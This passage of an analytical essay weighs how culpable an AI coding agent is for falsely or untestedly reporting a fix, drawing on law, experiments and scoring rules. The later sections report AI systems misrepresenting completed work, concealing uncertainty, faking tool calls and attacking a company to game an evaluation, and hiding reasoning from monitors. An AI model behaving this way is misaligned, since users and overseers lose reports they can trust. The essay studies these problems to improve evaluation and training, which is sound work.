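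An investigator might try to show that U is as culpable as L by rerunning U's session with a failed test result inserted. If the agent still reported success, this would show that U was willing to lie and may have had as little regard for the user as L did. But on Sarch's approach, it wouldn't make U's actual report as culpable as L's, because U hadn't seen the fix fail when it sent the message. Alexander and Ferzan, who blame people only for the risks they release, would agree.

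### Which arguments need a liar that aims to deceive

L may have lied without trying to deceive the user. Like the frightened witness who doesn't expect anyone to believe his testimony, it might have written "fixed" only because its instructions called for a closing statement. Some of the arguments for treating lying as worse don't apply to such a liar.

| Argument | What the liar must aim at | Effect on the gap between L and U |
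|---|---|---|
| Purpose can outweigh probability | The user's loss | Widens it if only L has this aim, and narrows it if both do |
| Near-certainty is disproportionately bad | Nothing | Widens it |
| A lie is an attack | Keeping the user deceived | Widens it if only L has this aim |
| Deception manages the listener's beliefs | Making the user believe the report | Small, because U also hides its doubt |
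| Insincerity is wrong in itself | Nothing | Widens it, but less so if 0.70 is enough for U to count as insincere |

If an investigator has only L's failed test and its message, only the arguments from near-certainty and insincerity clearly apply. They support blaming U less than L, perhaps less than 71% as much. To add blame for an attack on the user's judgment, the investigator would need evidence that L was trying to keep the user deceived, such as an attempt to talk them out of running the test, and the same evidence would count against U.

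## Sixth step: compare the verdict with law and with lay judgment

On the risk-based theory, U's untested report deserves about 71% as much blame as L's lie. Courts have judged speakers like U for more than two hundred years, and some legal rules put U and L in the same category while others separate them. An investigator needs to know why a rule exists before using it as evidence about blame. A rule might group U with L because they are equally bad, or only because it is hard to prove what a defendant knew.

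### Deceit and honest belief

In English law, someone who loses money by relying on a fraudulent statement can sue the speaker for deceit. The leading case is *Derry v Peek* (1889), decided by the House of Lords. The directors of a tramway company had stated in a prospectus that the company had the right to use steam power. In fact it needed the Board of Trade's consent, which the directors took for granted and the Board then refused. An investor who had bought shares because of the prospectus sued the directors.

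Lord Herschell reviewed a century of cases and concluded that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it is true, or makes it recklessly, not caring whether it is true. He counted such recklessness as a lack of belief, since a person who doesn't care whether a statement is true can't really believe it. An honest belief in the statement therefore defeats a claim of deceit. The directors had honestly believed what they wrote, so they won.

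"Reckless" has a different meaning in the law of deceit than in the Model Penal Code. G, which did not test its fix but thought it 90% likely to work, may be reckless under the Code because it consciously took a risk. But G committed no fraud, because it honestly believed its report. U thought its fix only 30% likely to work and did not believe its report, so it is as liable for deceit as L. The law of deceit therefore separates U from G, while the Code's basic definitions separate L from U.

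Lord Herschell also explained why a speaker who doesn't believe their own statement is guilty of fraud. Anyone who makes a statement for another person to act on guarantees at least that they believe it, because the listener will assume they do. On this account, U's guarantee about its own belief is false whether or not the fix works, so its wrong isn't really a gamble.

Some judges had wanted a stricter rule. In an earlier case, Lord Chelmsford had said that a speaker commits deceit if they have no reasonable grounds for their belief, even if the belief is sincere. The House of Lords rejected this. Lord Herschell said that a careless or gullible speaker might be blameworthy but was not fraudulent. He said poor grounds matter only as evidence, since a court may doubt that a speaker ever held a belief with no sensible basis at all.

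That inference is weaker for coding agents than for people. Kaddour and colleagues found that models often gave failed repairs a high chance of success, so an agent's groundless confidence may well be sincere. Evidence that an agent avoided a check is stronger. Lord Herschell said that if someone had shut his eyes to the facts or deliberately avoided inquiring, he would conclude that the person lacked an honest belief and was "just as fraudulent" as one who knew the truth.

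That phrase comes close to implying that L and U deserve equal blame, but a successful claim for deceit leads to compensation based on the user's loss. If the user lost 100 units by relying on the report, L and U would each owe 100. The speaker's motive doesn't affect liability either. L would be liable even if it had written "fixed" to keep thieves away, although under Alexander and Ferzan's theory that reason would make L much less culpable. The equal treatment of L and U in deceit is therefore better evidence of who should bear the loss than of how much blame each deserves.

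Lord Herschell reached his conclusion reluctantly. He thought people who invite the public to invest should take care that what they say is true, but that Parliament would have to make carelessness a ground for claims. Parliament did this for company prospectuses in 1890. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords accepted that careless statements could create liability in some other relationships. A user might therefore have a claim against a person who behaved like G or N, without having to prove fraud.

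### Defamation and serious doubts

American defamation law also groups reckless falsehood with knowing falsehood. Under the Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues over a false statement about their official conduct must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court called this "actual malice", though it has nothing to do with spite.

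The US Supreme Court explained reckless disregard in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). In 1962, a candidate in Louisiana named St. Amant read out a union member's answers to his questions in a televised speech. One answer falsely suggested that a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson, had taken money from the local union's president. Thompson sued and won $5,000. The Louisiana Supreme Court upheld the award, partly because St. Amant had relied on one informant and hadn't checked the story with people at the union office.

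The US Supreme Court reversed the decision. Thompson needed evidence that St. Amant had serious doubts about the statement, and his failure to investigate did not prove that he had any. St. Amant had known the informant for about eight months, and the man had sworn to his answers. St. Amant also testified that he had confirmed other parts of the man's story.

U would satisfy this test, since an agent that thinks its report is 70% likely to be false has serious doubts about it. G probably wouldn't, and N certainly wouldn't, because it never considered failure. An agent that put the chance of falsity at 40% is a less clear case. It arguably has the "serious doubts" the justices wrote of, but they also quoted an earlier case that required awareness of "probable falsity", and a 40% chance is less than probable.

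Like Alexander and Ferzan, the majority held that not checking isn't enough if the speaker had no doubts. But their reason for sparing N's counterpart from liability had little to do with how much blame it deserved. They conceded that their test might encourage publishers not to inquire, but accepted this because people who feared being sued for honest mistakes might keep quiet about public officials, whom the public has a strong interest in discussing. The Constitution therefore has to protect some false statements as well as true ones.

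Justice Fortas dissented. He thought St. Amant had a duty to check such a serious accusation, and that a false statement should be protected only if the speaker had checked it in good faith. His view fits work reports better than the majority's does. If fear of blame makes a coding agent less willing to write an unqualified "fixed", the user loses very little, because the agent can still write "Fixed, not tested". But a citizen who has to verify every accusation before repeating it may say nothing instead.

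### False claims for public money

The False Claims Act makes people liable for "knowingly" submitting false claims for payment to the US government. The Act defines the word broadly. According to the US Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), it covers three states of mind:

- actual knowledge that the claim is false
- deliberate ignorance, meaning that the person is aware of a substantial risk that the claim is false and intentionally avoids finding out
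- reckless disregard, meaning that the person is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submits it anyway

U fits the last description, and would also fit the second if it skipped the test to avoid learning the result. G might also be covered if a one-in-ten risk counts as substantial. This wording, unlike the law of deceit as Lord Herschell stated it, could cover a speaker who on balance believed the claim.

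In the SuperValu litigation, private parties accused pharmacy chains of overcharging two public health programmes. The programmes often paid no more than a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The plaintiffs had evidence that one chain, Safeway, charged $10 for a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug in 94% of its cash sales, while reporting "usual and customary" prices as high as $108. They also had emails in which executives seemed worried that officials would find out about the discounts.

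The lower court had ruled for the pharmacies without considering what they believed. It reasoned that someone else could reasonably have read "usual and customary" to mean the undiscounted price, so the pharmacies couldn't have known that their claims were false. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning, holding that if the pharmacies thought their claims were false, it didn't matter that someone else might have made the same claims honestly.

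The same reply answers a possible defence of U. Even if the edit looked sound and most competent agents would have been confident in it, U thought it had probably failed, so it can't rely on other agents' confidence. The ruling's test also concerns what a defendant thought when submitting the claim, not afterwards. Alexander and Ferzan would agree on both points. But the pharmacies may have believed their claims were false, so the ruling is less informative about an agent that is sincerely confident for bad reasons.

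A defendant who loses can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, so the remedy goes beyond compensation. The same remedy applies to all three states of mind, but this doesn't show that Congress thought them equally blameworthy. Congress had reasons to deter careless billing and to make it harder for contractors to plead ignorance, and the justices explained the three categories by comparing them with common-law fraud, not by weighing the blame in each.

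### Perjury and other false statements

Criminal offences of false statement differ in what they require. Under the main federal perjury statute, a witness commits perjury by wilfully stating under oath something material that they do not believe to be true, and the Code defines perjury similarly. So the prosecution doesn't have to show that the witness believed the statement was false. If U were a human witness and swore that the bug was fixed, its lack of belief would be enough. G would not be guilty of perjury, because it believed its report.

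Other federal statutes require knowledge. One covers people who "knowingly" make false declarations in court, and another covers people who "knowingly and willfully" make false statements to the government. L would know that its statement was false. If knowledge means practical certainty, U would not know this, and a prosecutor would need another rule to treat its doubts as knowledge.

So even the criminal law does not treat U uniformly. Perjury law requires less than the other statutes in this respect, although perjury is a serious crime. Perhaps this is because an oath makes the witness's own belief part of what they vouch for. If so, the offence is closer to Lord Herschell's guarantee of belief than to a measure of risk.

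### When a high probability counts as knowledge

Under one of the Code's own rules, U's doubts can count as knowledge. When an offence requires a person to know that some fact exists, it is enough that they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. For the payment bug, the fact is that the bug is still there, which makes the report false.

The Code doesn't specify how high the probability has to be. Simons, in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, thinks the drafters almost certainly meant more than 50%. The official commentary supports this, because it describes an Ohio definition based only on what is "probable" as broader than the Code's. The drafters may therefore have wanted a figure well above 50%, and 70% could be enough.

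In an example from Simons, Ben has the same credence as U: he thinks there is a 70% chance that a package contains drugs, and he chooses not to find out. The exception would apply if he still believed the package contained no drugs, but Simons says that this combination "borders on incoherence". U may hope that the bug is gone without believing it. If 70% is high enough, the Code would treat U as knowing that its report was false, and the basic distinction between L's knowledge and U's recklessness would disappear.

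The exception is a problem at lower probabilities. Simons imagines Jen and Ken, who each see a 40% chance that a package contains drugs. Jen concludes that it doesn't, while Ken reaches no conclusion. If 40% counted as a high probability, Ken would count as knowing and Jen would not, though they saw the same risk. If the user stood to lose 100 units, the risk-based theory would give two agents in their position the same score of 40.

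Scholars also disagree about whether the rule applies to everyone who sees a high probability. Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, argue that it was meant only for the willfully ignorant. The Code already defines knowledge elsewhere, and that definition would have no purpose if this one covered every case. The commentary describes someone who is aware that a fact probably exists but doesn't determine whether it does. U fits even this narrower reading, since it had a test and didn't run it.

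Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, thinks the rule is both too narrow and too broad as a definition of willful ignorance. It is too narrow because a person who sees only a 30–40% chance of drugs in a suitcase can still deliberately avoid looking. It is too broad because it also covers someone who sees a 60% chance, can't feasibly investigate and makes no effort to stay ignorant. Sarch says this second person is merely reckless. In work reports, the second objection applies to an agent that is 70% sure its fix has failed but has no test available. Under the Code's wording, that agent might count as knowing the fix failed, even though it didn't avoid finding out.

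The rule also covers only existing facts, so U might count as knowing that its report is false but not as knowing that the user will lose money.

This rule doesn't require a court to find that U is as bad as L. It makes knowledge easier to prove by lowering the level of confidence that a prosecutor must show the defendant had. Simons considers a more explicit version of this idea, in which the law would define knowledge as believing that a fact is more likely than not. He says a person convicted on that basis should receive a lighter punishment than one who was almost certain. His suggestion fits the risk-based theory, under which U and L can share a label without deserving the same blame.

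### Willful blindness and the claim of equal blame

Willful blindness is the rule most directly defended on the ground of equal blame. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He testified that a stranger had paid him $100 to drive it and that he didn't actually know the car contained drugs. The court upheld an instruction that let the jury convict him of a crime requiring knowledge if he was ignorant only because he had deliberately avoided learning the truth.

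The current federal test comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The US Supreme Court said that recklessness alone is not enough.

U probably meets the first requirement, but its failure to run the test may not meet the second. As Simons describes the decision, the justices seem to require active steps. An agent would take such a step if it removed the payment test from the project before running the others, so as not to see it fail. Some lower courts accept a purely mental decision not to inquire, which would cover an agent that skipped the test because it didn't want to see the result. But even these courts distinguish avoidance from indifference, and an agent that skipped the test only to save 2 units of effort looks indifferent.

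The justices in *Global-Tech* said the traditional reason for the willful ignorance doctrine is that people who blind themselves to the facts are "just as culpable" as those who know (quoted in Sarch 2017, *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine*). Sarch thinks this is true only in some cases. One of his counterexamples is Patty, who doesn't look inside her son's crate because she wants to protect her relationship with him. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives a similar case of a lawyer who, because of her professional duties, doesn't investigate her doubts about a client's testimony.

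Sarch bases his own account on a duty to investigate. A person who suspects an act may be wrong should take reasonable steps to find out before doing it. If U had such a duty, U broke it, because it could easily have run the test. Alexander and Ferzan consider a willfully ignorant person simply reckless, like the courier who saw only a 1 percent chance of carrying drugs.

Breaking the duty by avoiding the test would have to add 29 units of blame to raise U's score to L's. Sarch thinks a person who sees a 40% chance can also be willfully blind, and for that person it would have to add 59. There is no obvious reason why the same omission should add exactly the missing amount each time. Avoidance may make an agent more culpable, but it is implausible that it always makes the agent as culpable as a liar.

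Husak and Callender also resist equal blame as a general rule. According to Simons, they think willfully blind defendants are sometimes less culpable than knowing ones and sometimes more, and conclude that willfully blind defendants should receive less punishment.

The other justification for the doctrine is practical. People who expect trouble can avoid learning incriminating facts, which makes it hard for prosecutors to prove knowledge. In an insider-trading case Simons discusses, a trader told a recruit that he was better off not knowing where the trader's tips came from. A conviction there may be good policy even if the defendant was less culpable than someone who knew the source.

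This practical reason carries less weight for someone investigating a work report. A court has to decide whether the defendant is guilty of a particular crime, and he may go free for lack of proof. The investigator can say that U was 70% sure of failure and score it at 70, without having to choose between calling it a liar and clearing it. If the investigator can't tell whether the agent was 70% or 99% sure, he should report that uncertainty rather than assume 99%.

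The rules can now go side by side. The last column separates claims about blame from other reasons for treating U like L.

| Rule | Does it group U with L? | Does it include G? | Does the grouping rest on equal blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | Yes, because U lacks honest belief | No | Partly, but the remedy compensates for the loss |
| Actual malice in defamation | Yes, because U has serious doubts | Probably not | No, it limits the protection of speech |
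| False Claims Act | Yes | Possibly | No, it widens liability for taking public money |
| Federal perjury | Yes, because U doesn't believe its statement | No | No, lack of belief is part of the offence |
| Code's high-probability rule | Yes, if 70% is high enough | No | No, it lowers what a prosecutor must prove |
| Willful blindness | Only if U deliberately avoided the test | No | Yes in the traditional account, but it also helps with proof |

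### Experiments on knowledge and recklessness

The law's categories are useful only if the people who apply them can tell them apart. Simons summarises several experiments on this question, some of which he helped to carry out. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Francis Shen and colleagues tested how well ordinary people could sort cases into the Code's four mental states. People did well with purpose and negligence but poorly with knowledge and recklessness, which they had trouble separating.

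Perhaps the Code's wording had confused them. In *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014), Matthew Ginther and colleagues improved the definitions of knowledge and recklessness, but people still had great difficulty sorting the cases correctly. A jury might therefore treat L and U alike because it had misclassified one of them, not because it thought they deserved the same blame.

A later study by Ginther and colleagues, *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), deals more directly with blame. Simons reports that its participants could apply the four categories in a way that largely matched the Code's ranking. But they tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment even where legislatures and courts usually require knowledge. Such people would probably want to hold U responsible as well as L. They might not blame the two equally, though, since a person can think both acts deserve punishment but one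 deserves more.

Iris Vilares and colleagues (2017) found a detectable difference in brain activity between knowledge and recklessness, and suggested as a "proof of principle" that brain data could sometimes show which state a person was in. This is some evidence that the law's two categories correspond to different states of mind, even though observers find them hard to tell apart.

The finding is compatible with the risk-based theory. Someone who is certain of a fact and someone who is unsure have different beliefs, so we would expect their brains to differ. Alexander and Ferzan deny only that this difference affects blame beyond the size of the perceived risk. Finding a boundary in the brain wouldn't refute them, just as being able to tell 70% from 99% in a model's activations wouldn't show that L had done a different kind of wrong.

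Outcomes and moral disapproval can also distort what people think an actor had in mind. In another study that Simons cites, Beattey and Fondacaro (2018) found that people surprisingly often attributed purpose to defendants whom legal experts would call only reckless or negligent. Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) found that professional judges, like other people, were more likely to call an act intentional when its foreseen effect was bad, a pattern philosophers call the Knobe effect.

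If people judge AI agents in the same way, someone who has just lost 100 units may mistake a report that the agent merely doubted for a deliberate lie. To guard against this, an investigator could ask one person to estimate the agent's credence from the transcript without telling them whether the fix worked, and then ask another person to assess the loss.

Simons thinks the willful blindness doctrine is defensible in principle, but he wants courts to suspend or narrow it until research shows that jurors can apply it accurately and consistently. In the hundreds of recent cases he read, judges usually told juries to look for awareness of a "high probability" but almost never said what that meant. Convictions under the doctrine are therefore weak evidence that jurors thought the defendants were as bad as people who knew.

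### What agreement can show about blame

Legal rules and popular opinion can't prove what someone deserves. Lawmakers also want to compensate victims, deter fraud and keep trials manageable, so a rule may serve those aims and still be wrong about blame. Ordinary people may have confused one mental state with another or reacted to the harm. Alexander and Ferzan can accept that courts have good reasons to group U with L and still hold that U deserves less blame.

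But defenders of the risk-based theory can't dismiss ordinary judgments altogether, because their arguments rely on readers' reactions to cases such as Darla's game of Russian roulette and the twenty rifles. If they count those reactions, they must also count reactions that go against the theory.

The most useful judgments would come from people who knew exactly how likely each agent thought failure was, didn't know the outcome, and rated blame separately from punishment and compensation. An experiment could keep the message, stakes and reasons the same for L and U and vary only U's credence in failure. If blame ratings rose steadily with that credence, the result would support the theory, while a sudden jump near certainty would support the view that lying is worse in kind.

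A jump near 50% would fit the law of deceit better, because a speaker stops having an honest belief at roughly that point. The theory's figures put U closer to L than to G, so the theory and the law of deceit seem to agree about U. They disagree about an agent whose credence in failure is 0.51. Assuming this agent doesn't believe its own report, the law of deceit would still group it with L, but its score under the theory is slightly closer to G's. Anyone defending the law's grouping as a judgment about blame would have to show that saying what one doesn't believe matters more than the size of the risk.

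## Seventh step: decide how to penalise the report in evaluation and training

Evaluators score agents to compare them. Developers also use scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly scored behaviour more common. Someone who accepts the risk-based theory has to decide how much to lower an agent's score for reporting "fixed" without qualification.

### Three ways to penalise a flat claim

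An evaluator who followed the theory exactly would penalise every unqualified claim according to the harm the agent expected from it, whether or not the claim proved true. U, which did not test and thought failure 70% likely, would lose 70 points even if the bug happened to be gone.

A simpler policy penalises only false claims, at 100 points each. The evaluator then needs to know whether the bug is still there, but not what the agent believed. A harsher policy adds an extra penalty for lies, say 50 points whenever the agent was almost certain its claim was false.

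| Version | Charge for perceived risk | Average fine for false claims | Average fine with the surcharge for lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (saw the fix fail) | 99 | 99 | 149 |
| U (thinks failure likely) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| G (thinks success likely), if it is right about its chances | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| G, if its fixes really fail 70% of the time | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| N (gave failure no thought), if its fixes fail 70% of the time | 0 | 70 | 70 |

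If agents judge their own work accurately, penalising perceived risk and penalising false claims produce the same average penalty. An evaluator can therefore reproduce the theory's ranking over many reports without finding out what any agent believed. The two policies differ on single reports. When only false claims are penalised, a U whose claim happens to be true gets no penalty, while a G whose claim happens to be false gets a penalty of 100, ten times its score under the theory. That would be unfair as a verdict on one report, but it matters less in training, where the model learns from many attempts.

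The arguments that near-certainty and insincerity make a lie worse give some support to the surcharge, but it can also discourage testing. Suppose an agent intends to write "fixed" whatever happens. If it skips the test, its expected fine is 70. If it runs a reliable test, it has a 70% chance of seeing a failure and then lying about it, so its expected fine is 0.70 × 150 = 105. An agent willing to report a failure doesn't have this reason to skip the test.

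### A scoring rule for work reports

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. A correct answer usually earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. If evaluators graded work reports this way, U would expect 0.3 points for bluffing with a flat claim and none for disclosing its doubt.

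They propose putting a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t). An agent whose chance of being right is c can then expect this score for answering:

**c − (1 − c) × t ÷ (1 − t)**

The result is positive only if c is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

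To apply the rule to work reports, we can treat "fixed" as an answer and "Fixed, not tested" as "I don't know". U's expected score for the flat claim is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so U does better by disclosing that the fix is untested. L's expected score for the flat claim is −2.96. G's is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so G does better with the flat claim.

The rule also rewards testing. A reliable test lets an agent avoid claiming success when the fix doesn't work, which raises U's expected score from 0 to 0.3 and G's from 0.6 to 0.9. Both should run the test if the effort it takes is equivalent to less than 0.3 points.

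Now suppose U wrongly estimates its chance of success at 0.9, so it expects the flat claim to earn 0.6 points and sends it. Since its fixes work only 30% of the time, such reports average −1.8 points. The rule doesn't stop the first report, but repeated losses in training would push U towards lower confidence or more disclosure. A penalty based on perceived risk would be only 10 points instead of 70 and would give U little reason to change.

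The choice of threshold matters. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. In the payment example, we know the harm. If the agent discloses that it didn't test, the user spends 2 units on a test. Compared with disclosing, a true flat claim saves the user 2 units and a false one costs the user 98 more. The penalty should therefore be 49 times the reward, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.98. At that threshold, G expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 49 = −4 from a flat claim, so it should disclose too. A threshold of 0.75 would suit a user who stood to lose only 8 units.

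Kalai and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's answers at several thresholds, which could help an investigator estimate what an agent believed. If an agent writes "fixed" at a threshold of 0.5 but discloses at 0.75, it is behaving as though its chance of success is between those values. This evidence doesn't depend on what the agent writes in its reasoning. But mentioning a penalty might make an agent like N think about failure for the first time.

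Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 already reports a test of factual questions that uses the same rule with a threshold of 0.5, subtracting wrong answers from right ones and giving abstentions zero. Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor Opus 4.8's, and its rate of false answers was 6% higher. If these are percentage points, Opus 5 scores 5 points higher than Opus 4.8 under this rule, but it would score 7 points lower with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer.

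### How developers classify false reports

For the same document, Anthropic ran about 3,200 sessions in which one model probed Opus 5's behaviour in simulated scenarios and another scored it. One measure, "false completion claims", covers saying that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't. The definition doesn't mention what the model believed. Intentional deception of users and failure to disclose bad or lazy behaviour are separate measures.

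Claude Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of Anthropic's assessment and noted evidence that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to study multi-agent settings and develop new measures of overconfidence. An agent that relays a claim it doubts is like U, while one that trusts its subagent is more like G. A measure of false completion claims counts both cases when the relayed claim is false.

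OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026) describes a monitor that reads coding agents' reasoning and grades misaligned behaviour by severity. The card lists "overclaiming success" and "overstating confidence" as examples of mostly low-severity behaviour. Yet in one case, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified" when the model knew this was false, which makes the case much closer to L's report than to U's.

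For ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI has separate categories for misrepresenting completed work and concealing uncertainty. It estimated how often GPT-5.6 Sol would do each by having it continue past conversations. The model misrepresented work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty 10% less often, though OpenAI didn't correct for making many comparisons at once.

The table applies these categories to the payment bug, taking OpenAI's labels at face value.

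| Category | Does it cover L? | Does it cover U? | Does it cover U if the fix happens to work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: false completion claims | Yes | Yes | Only if "fixed" implies that the agent verified it |
| Anthropic: user deception | If L meant to deceive | If U meant to deceive | If U meant to deceive |
| Anthropic: failure to disclose bad or lazy behaviour | Yes | Probably | Probably |
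| OpenAI: overclaiming success | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| OpenAI: concealed uncertainty | Probably not, since L has almost no doubt | Yes | Yes |
| Smyth and colleagues: overclaiming | Yes, because its failed test contradicts the claim | Only if "fixed" implies a test | Only if "fixed" implies a test |

None of these categories separates lies from unverified claims by how sure the agent was. The definition Smyth and colleagues use comes closest in practice, though it would also count an agent that had honestly misread its own record. "Concealed uncertainty" fits U best, and it could cover a doubtful report that turned out to be true, as the theory requires.

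Outside work reports, developers do measure something closer to lying. Anthropic uses a test called MASK, which elicits a model's belief and then pressures the model to contradict it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false, when it judged them low in harm. Anthropic reported wrong answers to factual questions separately. A similar test for work reports would have to establish what the agent believed about its own work before it reported.

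### OpenAI's remedy for o3's false claims

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed the o3 model's false claims about what it had done on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure.

The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change. In OverclaimBench, which compares agents' accounts of file reviews with their transcripts, they falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, compared with 54.6% for the other nine models (pooled from the published counts). But they left gaps undisclosed without making that claim in another 45.2%, more than twice the others' 20.5%. In total, they were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete runs, compared with 75.1% for the others.

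Perhaps the training discouraged false statements but not silence. These figures can't show that, because they include no version of GPT-5.6 without the training. The models might have done even worse without it. An agent given an impossible task also has to admit that it couldn't finish, whereas the OverclaimBench agents had to admit that they hadn't finished work they could have done.

Smyth and colleagues offer two possible explanations for overclaiming in general. Graders may rate reports that admit gaps below those that claim completeness, so that training penalises disclosure. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, and the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. If the second explanation is right, a penalty for false claims would have little effect until developers added tasks so tedious that models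 sometimes stop early. In either case, the grader needs to see the transcript as well as the final message.

### Side effects of penalising doubt

Penalising an agent for the risk it perceived requires evidence of what it believed, and the clearest evidence is often its written reasoning. When Anthropic reviewed Opus 5's training, it found a case where the model wrote "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust" and then submitted a program it hadn't run. If the developer penalised lines like this, the model could avoid the penalty by running the program or disclosing that it hadn't. But it could also leave out the line, which takes less effort and would hide the problem from investigators.

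Some models may be able to do this. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Models also differ in how openly they record such choices. In OpenAI's tests with broken tools, GPT-5.5 more often wrote that it would answer as though it had made the changes. GPT-5.6 Sol might plan to disclose the failure and then present unverified work as complete. A penalty based only on written reasoning would punish GPT-5.5 more heavily than GPT-5.6 Sol for the same false report.

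The rest of the transcript isn't completely reliable either. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. Some agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Developers can reduce a model's incentive to hide doubts by rewarding admissions separately from the work. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes an experiment in which OpenAI sometimes rewarded a version of GPT-5 for its answer and at other times asked for a "confession" afterwards. The confession listed what the answer should have done and how well the answer had done it, and a separate model scored the confession. A confession could help an investigator, but it wouldn't protect a user who had already relied on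 the answer. To protect that user, the report itself has to include the admission.

Rewarding disclosure can also produce too much of it. Anthropic found that Opus 5's attempts to disclose its bad behaviour were sometimes over-dramatic or distracting. If an agent adds "not tested" to everything, even work it has tested, the user can't tell which fixes need checking. The scoring rule limits this by giving a correct flat claim a higher score than a disclosure.

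The labels behind a penalty may be unreliable too. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real scientific requests, had three judges assess each of 1,602 runs. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, but all three found it in only 12.9%. A developer who penalised every run flagged by any judge would penalise about four times as many as if all three had to agree. Averages over many runs may still help compare models, but they don't justify a heavy penalty for a single disputed report.

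### A duty to check

A penalty for perceived risk also favours overconfidence. The developer could correct this with a duty to check, penalising any agent that skips a test whose burden is smaller than the loss a reasonable agent would expect from skipping it. If such fixes fail 70% of the time, the burden of the test is 2 units and the expected loss is 70, so N and an overconfident G would both have broken the duty.

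This is the negligence standard that Alexander and Ferzan reject. But their objection is about what an agent deserves, while a developer uses a training penalty to make the model more likely to notice the risk next time, so the developer can penalise N in training and still record its culpability as zero.

The risk-based theory gives developers a reason to avoid penalties that encourage overconfidence, since they would themselves be taking a risk with users if they knowingly used one.
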